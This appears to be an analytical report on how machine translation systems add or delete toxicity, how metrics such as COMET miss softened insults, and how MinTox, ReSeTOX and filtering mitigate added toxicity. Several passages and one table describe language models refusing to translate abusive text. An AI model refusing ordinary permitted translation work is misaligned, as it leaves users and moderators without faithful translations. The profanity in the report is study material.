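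### The 2026 results

The researchers used OmniTOX to check four systems' translations of the BOUQuET sentences. NLLB-200 and Google's Gemma 3 were the baselines, and OMT-NLLB and OMT-LLaMA were the paper's new models. Every translation was into or out of English, so the results don't cover pairs such as French and Wolof.

| System | Flagged, into English | Flagged, out of English |
|---|---|---|
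| NLLB-200 (3B) | 1.10% | 0.07% |
| OMT-NLLB | 0.69% | 0.04% |
| OMT-LLaMA | 0.52% | 0.06% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.25% | 0.06% |

All the rates are below 1.5%, and the researchers conclude that the systems reliably preserve the toxicity of their sources. That conclusion is too strong because the BOUQuET sentences contain no toxicity to preserve. The experiment therefore did not test how the systems translate insults. The researchers acknowledge that such sentences may rarely trigger added toxicity.

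The thresholds came from the same dataset, which also makes the low rates less impressive. About 5% of the BOUQuET pairs exceed the thresholds by design. A system that translated much as the professionals did would exceed them about as often, and the probability rule would then remove most of those flags. The low rates probably mean that few outputs scored above 0.20, as one would expect from translations of harmless sentences.

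All four systems had higher rates into English than out of it, and for NLLB-200 the difference was about sixteenfold. The systems may add more toxicity in English, or OmniTOX may be better at recognising English insults, because it had far more training examples in English than in any other language except Spanish. English sentences may also pass the uncorrected probability rule more easily.

OMT-NLLB's result needs extra caution because the model uses the same encoder as OmniTOX. If the encoder represents a word incorrectly, the model could mistranslate it and the classifier could miss the error. The researchers avoided one of their own quality measures in another experiment for a similar reason.

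A harder set of sentences might well produce different results. In the 164-language study, a version of NLLB-200 of similar size averaged 0.36%, about five times the 0.07% in the table, although the two figures come from different detectors and sets of languages.

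## Detecting deleted toxicity, and why quality scores can miss it

The OmniTOX rule flags a translation when its corrected toxicity score is much higher than the source's. It never flags one whose score is much lower. Suppose that a system translates "Ferme-la, espèce d'idiot" as "Be quiet." and drops the insult. In this invented case, the mean raw scores are −3.0 for French and −2.0 for English, the source scores 1.5 and the output scores −2.5. The difference between the corrected scores is:

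Δ = (−2.5 + 2.0) − (1.5 + 3.0) = −5.0

The translation meets neither condition for a flag. Its Δ is far below any positive threshold, and a raw score of −2.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.08, but the rule requires more than 0.20.

### What a deletion test needs

A deletion test must flag large negative values of Δ. It must also apply the probability rule to the source instead of the output, because a system can delete toxicity only from a text that contains some. The test needs toxic sources, so the harmless BOUQuET sentences are unsuitable.

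Human raters should confirm that the source sentences are toxic. If a researcher picks the sentences with the highest classifier scores, some will be included only because the classifier overrated their toxicity. Faithful translations of those sentences will tend to score lower, and the drop will look like deleted toxicity.

Setting the threshold requires toxic text as well as harmless text. In *Omnilingual MT*, NLLB-200's translations of BOUQuET sentences out of English had an average Δ of −0.20, although the sources contained no toxicity to delete, so a small negative value is weak evidence of deletion. Harmless sentences can show how much Δ varies for harmless text, but it may vary more for insults. A better threshold would come from professional translations of toxic text that bilingual readers have confirmed to be as strong as the originals.

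Even a large drop can have several causes. These invented scores use the same French source and language means:

| Output | Output score | Δ | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shut up, you idiot." | 2.4 | −0.1 | Faithful translation |
| "Be quiet, silly." | −0.8 | −3.3 | Softening |
| "Be quiet." | −2.5 | −5.0 | Softening, with the insult omitted |
| "Close it." | −2.3 | −4.8 | Literal mistranslation of "ferme-la" |
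| "I can't translate abusive language." | −2.0 | −4.5 | Refusal |
| "Ferme-la, espèce d'idiot." | 1.5 | −1.0 | No translation |

With a threshold of −3.0, the test would flag the mistranslation and the refusal along with the two softened versions. These problems need different fixes, so the test also needs to check that the translation preserves the rest of the meaning, and it should count refusals separately.

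The test would also miss the last row. The system has returned the French unchanged, so the toxicity score stays high even though an English reader has learned nothing. Language identification software can catch this. *Omnilingual MT* found that quality metrics often failed to detect output in the wrong language, and corrected for this by multiplying each quality score by a language identifier's confidence that the output was in the right language.

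### Whether added toxicity matters more

*Omnilingual MT* follows earlier work in concentrating on added toxicity, which in the team's experience bothers users more than deleted toxicity. That is a reasonable priority for a general translation app. Most messages are harmless, and making a polite person sound abusive can damage a friendship or, as with the Palestinian construction worker, lead to an arrest.

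Readers rarely notice a missing insult, so deleted toxicity could be more common than added toxicity and still draw few complaints. Suppose that 2% of 100,000 messages are offensive, and that a system weakens or removes the offence in 10% of those and adds offence to 0.1% of the others. It would weaken or remove offence in 200 messages and add it to 98. These rates are invented, and nobody has good figures for the first one.

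How much harm each error does also depends on who is reading. A police officer deciding whether a message is a threat can ask for a second opinion on a translation that sounds alarming, but has no reason to question one that sounds harmless. The same is true of a lawyer sorting through thousands of foreign-language emails for evidence of harassment. A false alarm takes these readers some time to check, but they may never re-examine a threat that the translation softened.

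### Critical errors in both directions

Some researchers have treated the two errors as one category. In 2021, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) ran a competition to detect *critical errors*, meaning mistranslations that could have serious consequences for the user. The data came from comments on Wikipedia. The English to German set had about 8,000 sentence pairs for training and 1,000 each for development and testing. Three professional translators labelled every pair, and the majority decided whether it contained a critical error.

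The guidelines for those translators, which Specia, in *Critical error categories and examples*, set out, list five categories. One is "deviation in toxicity", which includes toxicity that the system introduced, deleted, mistranslated or left in the source language. The examples cover both directions:

| Source | What the translation says | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "What is the problem?" | "What is the problem? Not enough sex?" | Critical: profanity introduced |
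| "Stop editing my page! leave it fucking alone!" | "Stop editing my page!" | Critical: toxicity deleted |
| "Stop editing my page! leave it fucking alone!" | "Stop editing my page! leave it the fuck alone!" | No critical error |

The example of deleted toxicity loses a whole clause, so it doesn't show how a translator should judge "Stop editing my page! Leave it alone!", where only the swear word is missing. The definition covers toxic words mistranslated into non-toxic ones, which suggests that dropping the swear word is an error. But the guidelines also class the wrong level of formality as a matter of style, and they treat "I would recommend" as an acceptable translation of "I would strongly recommend". Two careful translators could therefore disagree about whether a softened insult is an error.

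Al Sharou and Specia (2022) report in *A Taxonomy and Study of Critical Errors in Machine Translation* that annotators of the 2021 data often disagreed about critical errors in general, and that the reason was unclear. They ran a smaller study that gave annotators more guidance and added two categories to the original five: wrong instructions, and other critical changes of meaning. They chose 100 of the English comments, half of them with offensive language or features such as misspellings, and translated them into Chinese, Italian and Arabic with Google Translate, Bing and Systran. Three translators per language labelled the results.

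The study measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

| Output language | Agreement on whether there was a critical error | Agreement on its type | Average number of toxicity errors per 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.833 | 0.624 | 16 |
| Italian | 0.752 | 0.548 | 24 |
| Arabic | 0.706 | 0.424 | 39 |

Toxicity was the most common error type in all three languages, as one would expect from a sample chosen partly for its offensive language. Annotators recorded only the type of the first critical error they found in a sentence, so the counts could miss some errors. Because the counts also combine added and deleted toxicity, the study can't show how often the systems removed an insult.

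For the toxicity category alone, kappa between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.34 to 0.97. The highest figure came from two Chinese translators who may have worked together despite instructions not to. In Italian and Arabic, agreement on toxicity was highest between the translator who had attended a training session and the one who had asked for clarification. The translators who worked from the written guidelines alone agreed less with the others. With only three people per language, this is weak evidence that training helps. Some disagreements arose because annotators read a fluent translation without checking the source, which would make them miss almost any deletion.

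A single translation can both add and remove toxicity. In one example, an English comment told a gay person to "piss off", used an anti-gay slur and ended with "#asshole". In Arabic, Google Translate turned "piss off" into "rape" and deleted "asshole", while Systran turned the slur into "human". Because Google's two errors push toxicity in opposite directions, its total score might barely change, and a test based on Δ alone could miss both. The systems also softened some strong words and strengthened some mild ones.

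### How deletion dropped out of later work

Later researchers adopted only part of the category. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* starts from "deviation in toxicity" but excludes deleted toxicity. *SeamlessM4T* quotes the full definition but excludes both deleted toxicity and toxic words left untranslated.

The same narrowing affected a newer test set for critical errors. For *SynCED-EnDe 2025*, Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2025) collected English sentences from Stack Exchange and British government guidance, translated them into German with DeepL, and had GPT-4o insert errors. For the toxicity category, they prompted the model to add mild hate or profanity that was not in the source. All 100 toxicity errors in the test set and all 800 in the training set are therefore additions. A detector could find many of them by reading only the German, because swearing stands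 out in government guidance, but it would need the source to find a deletion.

Detectors score much better on this set than on the 2021 data. Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, compared models on three English–German datasets. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing:

| Dataset | Share of training pairs with an error | XLM-R, an older model trained for the task | GPT-4o with a plain prompt | GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned |
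|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT 2021 | 28% | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| WMT 2022 | 6% | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| SynCED-EnDe | 50% | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The lowest scores came from the 2021 data, the only data from a task whose guidelines explicitly asked translators to mark deleted toxicity in real machine translations. Chopra and colleagues attribute the low scores to subtler changes of meaning. Inconsistent labels are another likely cause, since a model can't reliably match annotators who disagree. WMT warns that the 2022 task used a completely different kind of text and different annotations, so the jump from 0.51 to 0.92 is not progress on the same problem.

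None of these scores measures how well a detector catches deleted toxicity. The comparison reports no results by type of error, and according to Chopra and colleagues, the 2021 release did not label the types consistently. A detector could miss every softened insult and still score well by catching wrong names and numbers. The models in the table are old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones may do better.

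### What COMET measures

Developers usually judge translation quality with general metrics, which can miss deleted toxicity. COMET is a neural network trained to predict how people would rate a translation. It compares the output with the source and with a *reference*, a translation by a person. COMET-Kiwi predicts quality from the source and output alone, so it works where no reference exists. Both produce scores from roughly 0 to 1, which researchers often multiply by 100.

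A detector can be built on such a score. The Alan Turing Institute's software project *Critical Error Detection for Machine Translation* used COMET-Kiwi as its baseline and treated any translation below a chosen score as a critical error. This method can catch deleted toxicity only if losing an insult lowers the score.

One pair of translations in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* suggests that it may hardly do so. The source is the French post about a headache and a "casse couille" awakening, and the reference has "a pain in the ass of a wake-up":

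| Gemma's translation | COMET |
|---|---|
| "I have a headache, I had a rough awakening." | 72.70 |
| "I have a headache I had a shitty wake-up" | 73.02 |

The vulgar version scored 0.32 points higher. Nishimwe and colleagues treat differences under 0.5 as negligible, so by their standard the two translations are equally good. The vulgar version also benefited from sharing the word "wake-up" with the reference, though it lacks the reference's comma, which may have lowered its score.

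A single pair of translations illustrates the problem but doesn't prove that COMET ignores profanity. In the English tweet about "Merica", the same change of prompt raised the score of Gemma's German translation from 52.51 to 63.41. The new version contained a swear word, but it also restored two hashtags that the first had dropped or altered, and the human reference had no swear word. The hashtags may explain most of the gain. To isolate the effect of profanity, a researcher would need many pairs of translations that differ only in the offensive expression, with references that preserve it.

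COMET-Kiwi scored translations similarly under all four sets of rules given to the models. The researchers conclude that, within limits, it rates standard and non-standard wording about equally. This is limited evidence about softening, because all four sets told the models to keep open profanity and differed on matters such as hashtags, abbreviations and stretched words. More importantly, the rules that preserved the most non-standard language produced the worst COMET-Kiwi scores, below those for a plain request on three of the four datasets. A developer who chose prompts by this metric could therefore favour tidier translations, which in Gemma's case also had softer swearing.

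A plausible reason for both results is that a swear word is often a small part of a sentence's meaning, so a metric trained on ratings of overall quality can give a high score to a translation that gets everything else right. *Omnilingual MT* reports this weakness in a comparison of automatic scores with human judgments for four language pairs. The metrics were poor at identifying the most important words and detecting changes of register. In one case, a Swedish translation of "Sorry man, I am going to Shirdi" left out "man", and nothing else conveyed the informal tone. People scored it very low, while the metrics scored it much higher. Metrics might also penalise a translation only slightly for leaving out an insult such as "idiot".

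COMET-Kiwi is also only a rough guide to quality in general. In the same paper's comparison across many languages, its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.35 with human judgments, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Refusals affect an average score far more than softening does. Nishimwe and colleagues gave empty outputs a score of zero. If a model refuses 8% of posts and averages 75 on the rest, counting each refusal as zero lowers its average to 69. A model that softened every insult might lose less than a point. Anyone comparing the two averages would conclude that the second model handles offensive text better, even though it may have misrepresented many more posts.

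### A test protocol

A useful test would combine toxicity scores, which are cheap, with human judgments, which can tell a softened insult from a faithful one. No published study appears to have done all of the following, but most of the parts exist:

1. **Collect the sources.** Native speakers choose real texts containing insults, slurs, threats, hate speech without swear words, and disguised swearing. They add harmless texts on the same subjects to measure added toxicity. Professional translators then produce a faithful version and a deliberately softened version of each toxic text.
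2. **Run the systems.** Each system translates every text several times, since one attempt may produce a refusal and the next a translation. Language models receive both a plain request and an instruction to preserve the strength of the original.
3. **Set aside the failures.** Software and human checkers separate refusals, empty outputs, untranslated text and comments that the model has added. They look for refusals in every language involved.
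4. **Score the rest.** A classifier calculates Δ for each translation. The threshold is the value that 5% of the faithful professional translations fall below, so the test wrongly flags about one faithful translation in twenty.
5. **Ask bilingual judges.** Trained judges read the source and the output side by side without knowing which system produced it. They record separately whether the meaning survived, whether the target is the same, and whether the offence is weaker, equal or stronger. They check all the flagged translations and a random sample of the others.
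6. **Rate the strength.** Native speakers of the output language rank the machine translation against the two professional versions, without seeing the source.

Ratings of taboo words show only how offensive a word is compared with others in its own language. The last step avoids this problem because all three versions are in the same language. If people rank the machine translation of the French insult near "Be quiet, silly" and well below "Shut up, you idiot", the system has softened it. This result depends on the professional translators having matched the source's strength, so the bilingual judges should check their versions too.

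A language model could do some of the judging. When style matters, Nishimwe and colleagues recommend one that works from the same written rules as the translator. Researchers would first need to compare the model's judgments with those of the bilingual judges, especially if the model comes from the same developer as the system under test and might share that system's bias toward milder words.

Step 5 includes a random sample because the classifier will miss some deletions. Suppose a system refuses or fails to translate 40 of 1,000 toxic texts, leaving 960 translations. The classifier flags 210, and the judges confirm that 150 of those are weaker than the source. They also read 150 of the 750 unflagged translations and find that 12, or 8%, are weaker. That suggests about 60 of the 750 are weaker, although an estimate based on 12 cases is rough.

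An estimated 210 of the 960 translations, or 22%, were weakened. Counting only the confirmed flags would have given 16%. The 40 failures should be reported separately, as 4% of the original texts, with refusals listed on their own. Mistranslations that lost the insult along with the rest of the meaning should also be listed separately, because an instruction to preserve profanity won't correct a mistranslation of "ferme-la" ("shut up").

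## Reducing added toxicity without sanitizing the source

A remedy for added toxicity has to compare the output with the source, because a filter that checks only the output can't distinguish an added insult from a translated one. The simplest filter, which deletes every word on a toxicity list, would remove the "chatte" that NLLB-200 added, but it would also turn "Shut up, you idiot" into "Shut up, you", although the French speaker did say "idiot".

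Deleting words also damages the rest of the sentence. *ReSeTOX* reports that deletion produced Spanish such as "Hola soy un abuelo sin" ("Hi I'm a grandfather without"). In French, deletion almost quadrupled perplexity, which rises as a language model assigns a text a lower probability.

### Filtering the training data

A model can learn to add toxicity from training pairs that are toxic on only one side. For NLLB-200, Costa-jussà and colleagues therefore used software to count terms from their toxicity word lists on both sides of each pair and discard pairs whose counts differed too much. They proposed a cutoff of more than one term, because the lists were more reliable when they found several. They did not want to remove every toxic pair, because the model would then be unable to translate toxic words correctly, even in harmless uses.

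Their own test of filtering is hard to interpret. They trained models to translate between English and five other languages, and the number of added toxic items fell only from 208 to 197. For English to Venetian, it rose from 14 to 22. The filtered models also benefited from checks on sentence length, language and duplicates, so the toxicity filter may not have caused even the small overall improvement.

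The 164-language study, *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, isolated the toxicity filter. Its researchers trained models from English into eight languages on four versions of the data, and counted the toxicity that the word lists detected in the translations:

| Training pairs removed | Spanish | Kinyarwanda | Western Persian | All eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,320 | 3,697 | 700 | 17,080 |
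| Counts differ by more than one | 1,171 | 3,029 | 844 | 14,007 |
| Counts differ at all | 247 | 70 | 80 | 1,853 |
| Either side has a listed term | 0 | 55 | 53 | 1,304 |

Removing every unbalanced pair cut total detected toxicity by 89%. The looser rule, which matches the NLLB proposal, cut it by only 18% and increased it in three languages. The unfiltered French model translated unusually badly in general, so the French comparison is unreliable, but the strict rule's reduction is 91% without French.

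As the last row shows, a standard quality score reveals little about sanitizing. A model trained without any listed terms had no examples of "idiot" translated as an insult. Yet its Spanish score on chrF, which measures overlap with a human translation, was 49.9, compared with 50.1 for the unfiltered model. The test sentences were formal and almost free of toxicity, so they did not test whether the model could still translate an insult. The result for the strict rule has the same limitation.

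In principle, removing unbalanced pairs should also reduce softening, because it discards examples in which the translation has lost an insult. But this depends on the word lists. Suppose that the French list lacks "idiot" and the English list has it:

| English side of the pair for "Ferme-la, espèce d'idiot" | French count | English count | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shut up, you idiot." | 0 | 1 | Discard |
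| "Be quiet, silly." | 0 | 0 | Keep |

The filter would discard the faithful example and keep the softened one, so the model would learn to soften.

Meta also filtered unbalanced pairs for its speech and text model SeamlessM4T. *SeamlessM4T* reports 63% less added toxicity than OpenAI's Whisper in the languages both cover, and suggests that filtering may have contributed. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that filtering helped.

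### ReSeTOX: adjusting attention during translation

Filtering requires developers to train a new model. ReSeTOX, from 2023, instead changes an existing model's calculations as it translates. To choose the next piece of a translation, the model uses stored numbers called keys and values, which represent the words so far and control how much each one influences the choice. ReSeTOX intervenes in four steps:

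1. A toxicity classifier checks the partial translation.
2. If it is toxic, the software calculates a penalty for the model's current probabilities.
3. The software makes one small adjustment to the keys and values, in the direction that lowers the penalty.
4. The model predicts the piece again.

The penalty combines two terms:

L = α × L_m + (1 − α) × L_f

L_m is high when the model gives toxic options a high probability. L_f is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and original probabilities, a measure also used in preference training. The weight α balances the two terms, and the researchers set it to 0.8, which strongly favours removing toxicity.

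To calculate L_m, the software turns the classifier's toxicity scores into target probabilities:

θ(k) = exp(1 − toxicity of k) / sum of exp(1 − toxicity) over the likeliest options

L_m is then −Σ p(k) × ln θ(k), where p(k) is the model's probability for option k. In one of the paper's examples, NLLB-200 translated "a stinky guy" as "un gars putain", with a French swear word, and ReSeTOX changed it to the correct "un gars puant". Suppose that these were the only two options and that their toxicity scores were 1 and 0. The targets would be 0.269 for "putain" and 0.731 for "puant". With invented probabilities for the model, the penalty works out as follows:

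| | "putain" | "puant" | L_m | L_f | L with α = 0.8 | L with α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prediction | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.913 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Adjusted prediction | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.513 | 0.335 | 0.48 | 0.37 |

Switching to "puant" lowers the penalty when α is 0.8 but raises it when α is 0.2, because the lower value gives more weight to staying close to the original prediction.

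L_f keeps the translation close to the model's first prediction, not to the source. The penalty does not depend on whether the source is toxic, so if the classifier flagged "Shut up, you idiot", ReSeTOX would push the model away from "idiot" just as it did from "putain". The experiments avoided this problem by using only translations that had added toxicity to a clean source.

In those experiments, ReSeTOX reduced added toxicity by an average of 57% across 164 languages. On a separate set of formal sentences, translations kept an average of 99.5% of their original score on BLEU, another measure based on overlap with human translations. But in 37 of the 158 languages outside the main six-language test, both BLEU and chrF fell by a statistically significant amount. Some of these drops were small, such as the fall in BLEU from 19.55 to 19.15 for Najdi Arabic.

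The formal sentences contain almost no toxicity, so false alarms probably caused many of these losses. One French translation about human evolution originally included an explanation that "Homo Erectus" means upright man. ReSeTOX dropped the explanation when it used the word list as its classifier, probably because "homo" is also an anti-gay insult.

Three Spanish speakers compared 200 translations and generally rated the ReSeTOX versions more faithful and less toxic. However, they had instructions to prefer a missing phrase to a wrong one. For "I used to be a shaggy boy", they were to rate "Yo solía ser un chico" ("I used to be a boy") above a version that said "un chico de mierda" ("a shitty boy"). That is sensible when the source is clean, but it means the ratings partly rewarded deletion.

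ReSeTOX worked better on hallucinated toxicity than on mistranslations. The adjustment can make a model rely less on misleading words it has already generated, but it can't teach the model the right word. The researchers consider filtering more effective for errors learned from mismatched training pairs.

### MinTox: checking the source before barring a word

Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues (2024), in *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation*, introduced MinTox, which checks the source before it changes anything:

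1. The system translates the text normally.
2. A detector searches the output for toxic words. If it finds none, the user gets that translation.
3. If it finds any, the detector searches the source. If the source is also toxic, the user still gets the first translation.
4. If the source appears clean, the system translates it again and discards every partial translation that contains one of the detected words.

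The first row below is an example from the paper. The others show what the procedure would do with possible translations of the French insult, if both word lists include "idiot":

| Source | First output | Listed words in output? | Listed words in source? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Just so you know, I'm a stocky girl." | "…una chica estúpida" (a stupid girl) | Yes | No | "…una chica robusta" (a stocky girl) |
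| "Ferme-la, espèce d'idiot" | "Shut up, you idiot." | Yes | Yes | Unchanged |
| "Ferme-la, espèce d'idiot" | "Shut the fuck up, you idiot." | Yes | Yes | Unchanged |
| "Ferme-la, espèce d'idiot" | "Be quiet, silly." | No | Not checked | Unchanged |

MinTox corrects the invented insult and leaves the faithful one unchanged. It doesn't remove the added swear word in the third row, because it makes no corrections when the source contains any toxicity. It also can't repair the softened translation, because it acts only when the output is toxic.

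The researchers summarise the reduction in added toxicity as 25% to 95%. The figures below come from their measurements before and after MinTox. They used a small NLLB-200 model for written translation and SeamlessM4T for anything involving speech, and averaged the speech results over the language directions in which it had added toxicity:

| Type of translation | General sentences, into English | General sentences, out of English | HolisticBias sentences, out of English |
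|---|---|---|---|
| Text to text | Not reported | 94% | 93% |
| Speech to text | 94% | 83% | 87% |
| Speech to speech | 47% | 25% | 49% |
| Text to speech | 54% | 24% | 26% |

MinTox's results depended most on the type of output. MinTox bars words in written text, and SeamlessM4T then converts the text to sound in two more steps that MinTox doesn't control. The researchers also had to transcribe the speech before searching it for toxic words, and transcription errors could create or hide them.

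For written translation, MinTox removed more added toxicity than ReSeTOX and lowered quality less. On the general sentences, average BLEU fell from 17.96 to 17.29 with MinTox and to 16.59 with ReSeTOX. ReSeTOX removed less than 2% of the added toxicity in that test.

The researchers report that the reductions in speech translation were consistent across languages. Native speakers checked the speech-to-text output in Catalan, where confirmed toxic outputs fell from 231 to 21, and in Spanish, where they fell from 826 to 59. Of the 21 left in Catalan, 18 contained "porqueria" ("crap"). MinTox had barred one way of building the word, por + quer + ia, but the model could still produce it as por + qu + eria.

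### What replaces the barred word

Removing a toxic word does not guarantee a correct translation, because the model may not know the right word. In a preprint of the MinTox paper, Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues (2023) listed the possible results, with examples in Catalan:

| English source | Word barred | What the new translation contained |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm currently a plump father." | "estúpid" (stupid) | "robust" (sturdy), which they accepted as correct |
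| "I wonder what it'd be like to be a hearing-impaired girl." | "merda" (shit) | "noia de l'herring", which is nonsense |
| "I have a friend who is a hunky grandma." | "idiota" (idiot) | "burra" (donkey), an insult that the list missed |
| "I think swole women are the worst." | "folles" (crazy) | No adjective at all |

The researchers say that deleting words may preserve or improve quality, but the last example is arguably worse than the original error. The new sentence means "I think women are the worst", which turns a complaint about very muscular women into an attack on all women. An evaluation based on a word list would count this as a success because the sentence contains no listed word.

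The reductions of more than 90% in written translations overstate the improvement because the same word lists triggered the correction and measured its effect. An insult missing from the lists did not trigger a correction and was not counted. In Spanish, people confirmed 59 translations as toxic, but that count excludes 17 toxic translations that the list missed, 16 of which used "burro" as an insult.

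### When the detector misses an insult in the source

MinTox can also sanitize an offensive source text. Suppose again that the French list lacks "idiot". The system correctly translates "Ferme-la, espèce d'idiot" as "Shut up, you idiot", but the detector finds "idiot" in the English and nothing in the French. MinTox therefore treats the correct insult as an added one and bars it. The model may then produce another insult of similar strength, or a milder phrase such as "Be quiet, silly".

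The NLLB team's test of its word lists on translated internet comments gives some idea of how often this could happen. The lists found a toxic term in 63.6% of the French translations of toxic comments, but in only 55.9% did they also find one in the English source. MinTox would therefore have intervened in the remaining 7.7%, or about one in eight of the flagged translations. Some of those may also have contained an added insult, but the people who labelled the source comments had judged them all toxic.

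The problem is worse when the detector works better in the output language than in the source language. Suppose 1,000 insulting messages in a language with a poor word list are all translated faithfully into English. If the English list covers 700 of the insults and the source list covers 230, MinTox will bar a correct word in at least 470 translations. It would tone down the anger of people writing in less-studied languages more often than that of people writing in English or French.

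None of the MinTox results could reveal this failure. HolisticBias contains no listed toxic words in English, and the general sentences contain almost no toxicity, so MinTox had hardly any correctly translated insults to remove.

Developers could reduce the risk of sanitizing a toxic source by making the source check more sensitive than the output check. If the classifier has an adjustable threshold, they could set it to flag a source as toxic on fairly weak evidence, and the system would leave that source's translation unchanged. More added toxicity would survive, because a false alarm on a harmless source would also switch off the correction. For readers such as police officers, who are unlikely to question a mild translation, that would usually be better than wrongly softening a toxic one.

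### What developers use in 2025 and 2026

These methods date from 2022 to 2024. Meta combined filtering with MinTox for the speech translation models in *Seamless*, but more recent papers on translation models concentrate on general quality instead. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) describes a growing body of work that uses a training method called GRPO. The model writes several translations of the same sentence, a reward function scores them, and training makes the better ones more probable. The rewards vary:

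- *Omnilingual MT* (March 2026) gives half the weight to ChrF++, a version of chrF, and half to MetricX, a neural quality metric.
- *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) combines two models that estimate quality without a human translation, and checks that the output is in the right language.
- *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025), on a translation model from the Chinese company Tencent, has a language model score accuracy, fluency, consistency and cultural appropriateness.

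None of these rewards has a separate term for toxicity. The filters that *Omnilingual MT* describes for its artificial training pairs check the language, length and similarity of the two sides, but not whether one is more toxic than the other. The team used its toxicity classifier, OmniTOX, to examine the finished systems.

Better general translation quality should still reduce added toxicity. Many invented insults are mistranslations of rare words such as "stocky" or "gangly", and the MinTox team suggested that translating rare words more accurately would prevent them without any special treatment. The team pointed out that human translators look up difficult words. *Omnilingual MT* tested something similar by inserting up to 80 related translations from a database into the prompt. This generally improved quality scores, but the paper did not report whether it reduced added toxicity.

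A quality reward does less to preserve insults that belong in the translation. ChrF++ rewards overlap with a human translation, so if the human translator softened an insult, the reward favours softening too. A neural metric may give a softened translation and a faithful one almost the same score, as COMET did with Gemma's "rough awakening" and "shitty wake-up". GRPO trains the model on differences in reward between translations of the same sentence, and *Reference-Free Post-Training* notes that the model learns little when the rewards are nearly identical.

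Tencent's accuracy score covers omissions, mistranslations and hallucinations, so in principle it penalises both omitting an insult and inventing one. Its cultural appropriateness score, however, could reward removing insults if the judge considers swearing inappropriate in the output language.

A developer could instead build the comparison into the reward by subtracting points whenever the corrected toxicity scores of source and output differ, which would penalize softening as well as added toxicity. But the model might learn to match the scores without translating accurately, much as "burra" satisfied the word list.

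Users can also ask a language model for fidelity through instructions and examples, without retraining it. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) used a two-stage process with human reviewers to preserve harmful expressions in Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore. Toxicity that was implicit or depended on context was still difficult to detect and might be lost in translation. *Translate, then Detect* found that fine-tuning for translation can also reduce refusals. However, a model that agrees to translate an insult may still weaken it.

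## Translating hate speech for content moderation

When a platform translates posts to moderate them, the translation often goes through a toxicity classifier before a person reads it. If the translation softens the post, the classifier has no original to compare it with, so it will probably give the post a low score, and the platform will leave the post up. A translation that adds toxicity can lead the platform to remove an innocent post.

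### Why platforms translate before they classify

*Translate-then-classify* has two steps. Software translates a post, usually into English, and a toxicity classifier then scores the translation.

Platforms translate posts for moderation because many languages lack the labelled examples needed to train a classifier, and labelling them means paying native speakers to read a great deal of abuse. English has large collections of labelled posts, so a platform that can translate a language into English can use its English classifier straight away.

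A platform could instead train a classifier on labelled posts in one language and use it on posts in another. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, tested this across 14 languages and found that it worked much better for some pairs than for others. Of the factors they measured, similarity between the two languages best predicted success. This approach is therefore less useful for languages without a close relative that has plenty of labelled data.

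### How the losses multiply

Suppose that users write 1,000 hateful posts in a language that the platform has to translate. The translation model refuses 3% of them and softens 10% of the rest past recognition, and the English classifier catches 80% of the remainder. With these invented figures, the losses are:

| Step | Posts lost | Posts left |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts in the original language | – | 1,000 |
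| The model refuses 3% | 30 | 970 |
| The model softens 10% of the rest | 97 | 873 |
| The classifier misses 20% of the remainder | 175 | 698 |

With translation, the classifier catches about 698 of the 1,000 posts (1,000 × 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.80). A classifier that caught 80% of the posts in their original language would catch 800. Translation therefore increases the number of missed posts by about half, from 200 to 302. Of the 102 additional misses, about 78 are due to softening and 24 to refusals.

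However, a platform with such a good classifier for the original language would have little reason to translate. If the best classifier available for that language catches only 60% of the original posts, translating first still catches almost 100 more. With these figures, translation is better whenever the original-language classifier catches less than about 70%.

A classifier would probably pass an apology or an empty output as harmless, but the platform could fairly easily use software to detect these refusals and send those 30 posts to a person who reads the language. That could raise the total caught to about 728. Softened posts are harder to recover because nothing marks them as softened.

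The calculation assumes that the classifier would have caught 80% of the softened posts if they had been translated faithfully. If models mostly soften hate that was already subtle, the classifier might have missed many of those posts anyway, and softening would cause fewer missed posts than the table shows.

Added toxicity causes the opposite error. Suppose the 1,000 hateful posts arrive with 99,000 harmless ones, and translation makes 0.1% of the harmless posts, or 99, look hateful. The classifier flags about 79 of them, in addition to its usual false alarms. If the platform removes flagged posts automatically, it will remove these posts for something their writers didn't say.

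### Meta's comparison of 27 pipelines

*Translate, then Detect*, which researchers at Meta and two universities released in September 2025, tested how well translate-then-classify works. The researchers combined five translation systems and nine classifiers into 27 pipelines and ran them on human-written and human-labelled posts and comments in 17 languages. The translation systems were NLLB-200, GPT-4o, small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 models, and a version of the same Llama model with extra training in translation.

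The main comparison was with classifiers that worked on the original text but had not been trained on similar data. A platform without its own labelled posts would normally have to rely on such a classifier. The best translation pipeline beat the best of these classifiers in 13 of 16 languages.

The table below gives the AUC scores from *Translate, then Detect*, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

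| Language | Reads the original, no similar training data | Reads the original, similar training data | Translates first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.92 | – | 0.89 |
| Spanish | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| French | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Italian | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Portuguese | 0.69 | – | 0.79 |
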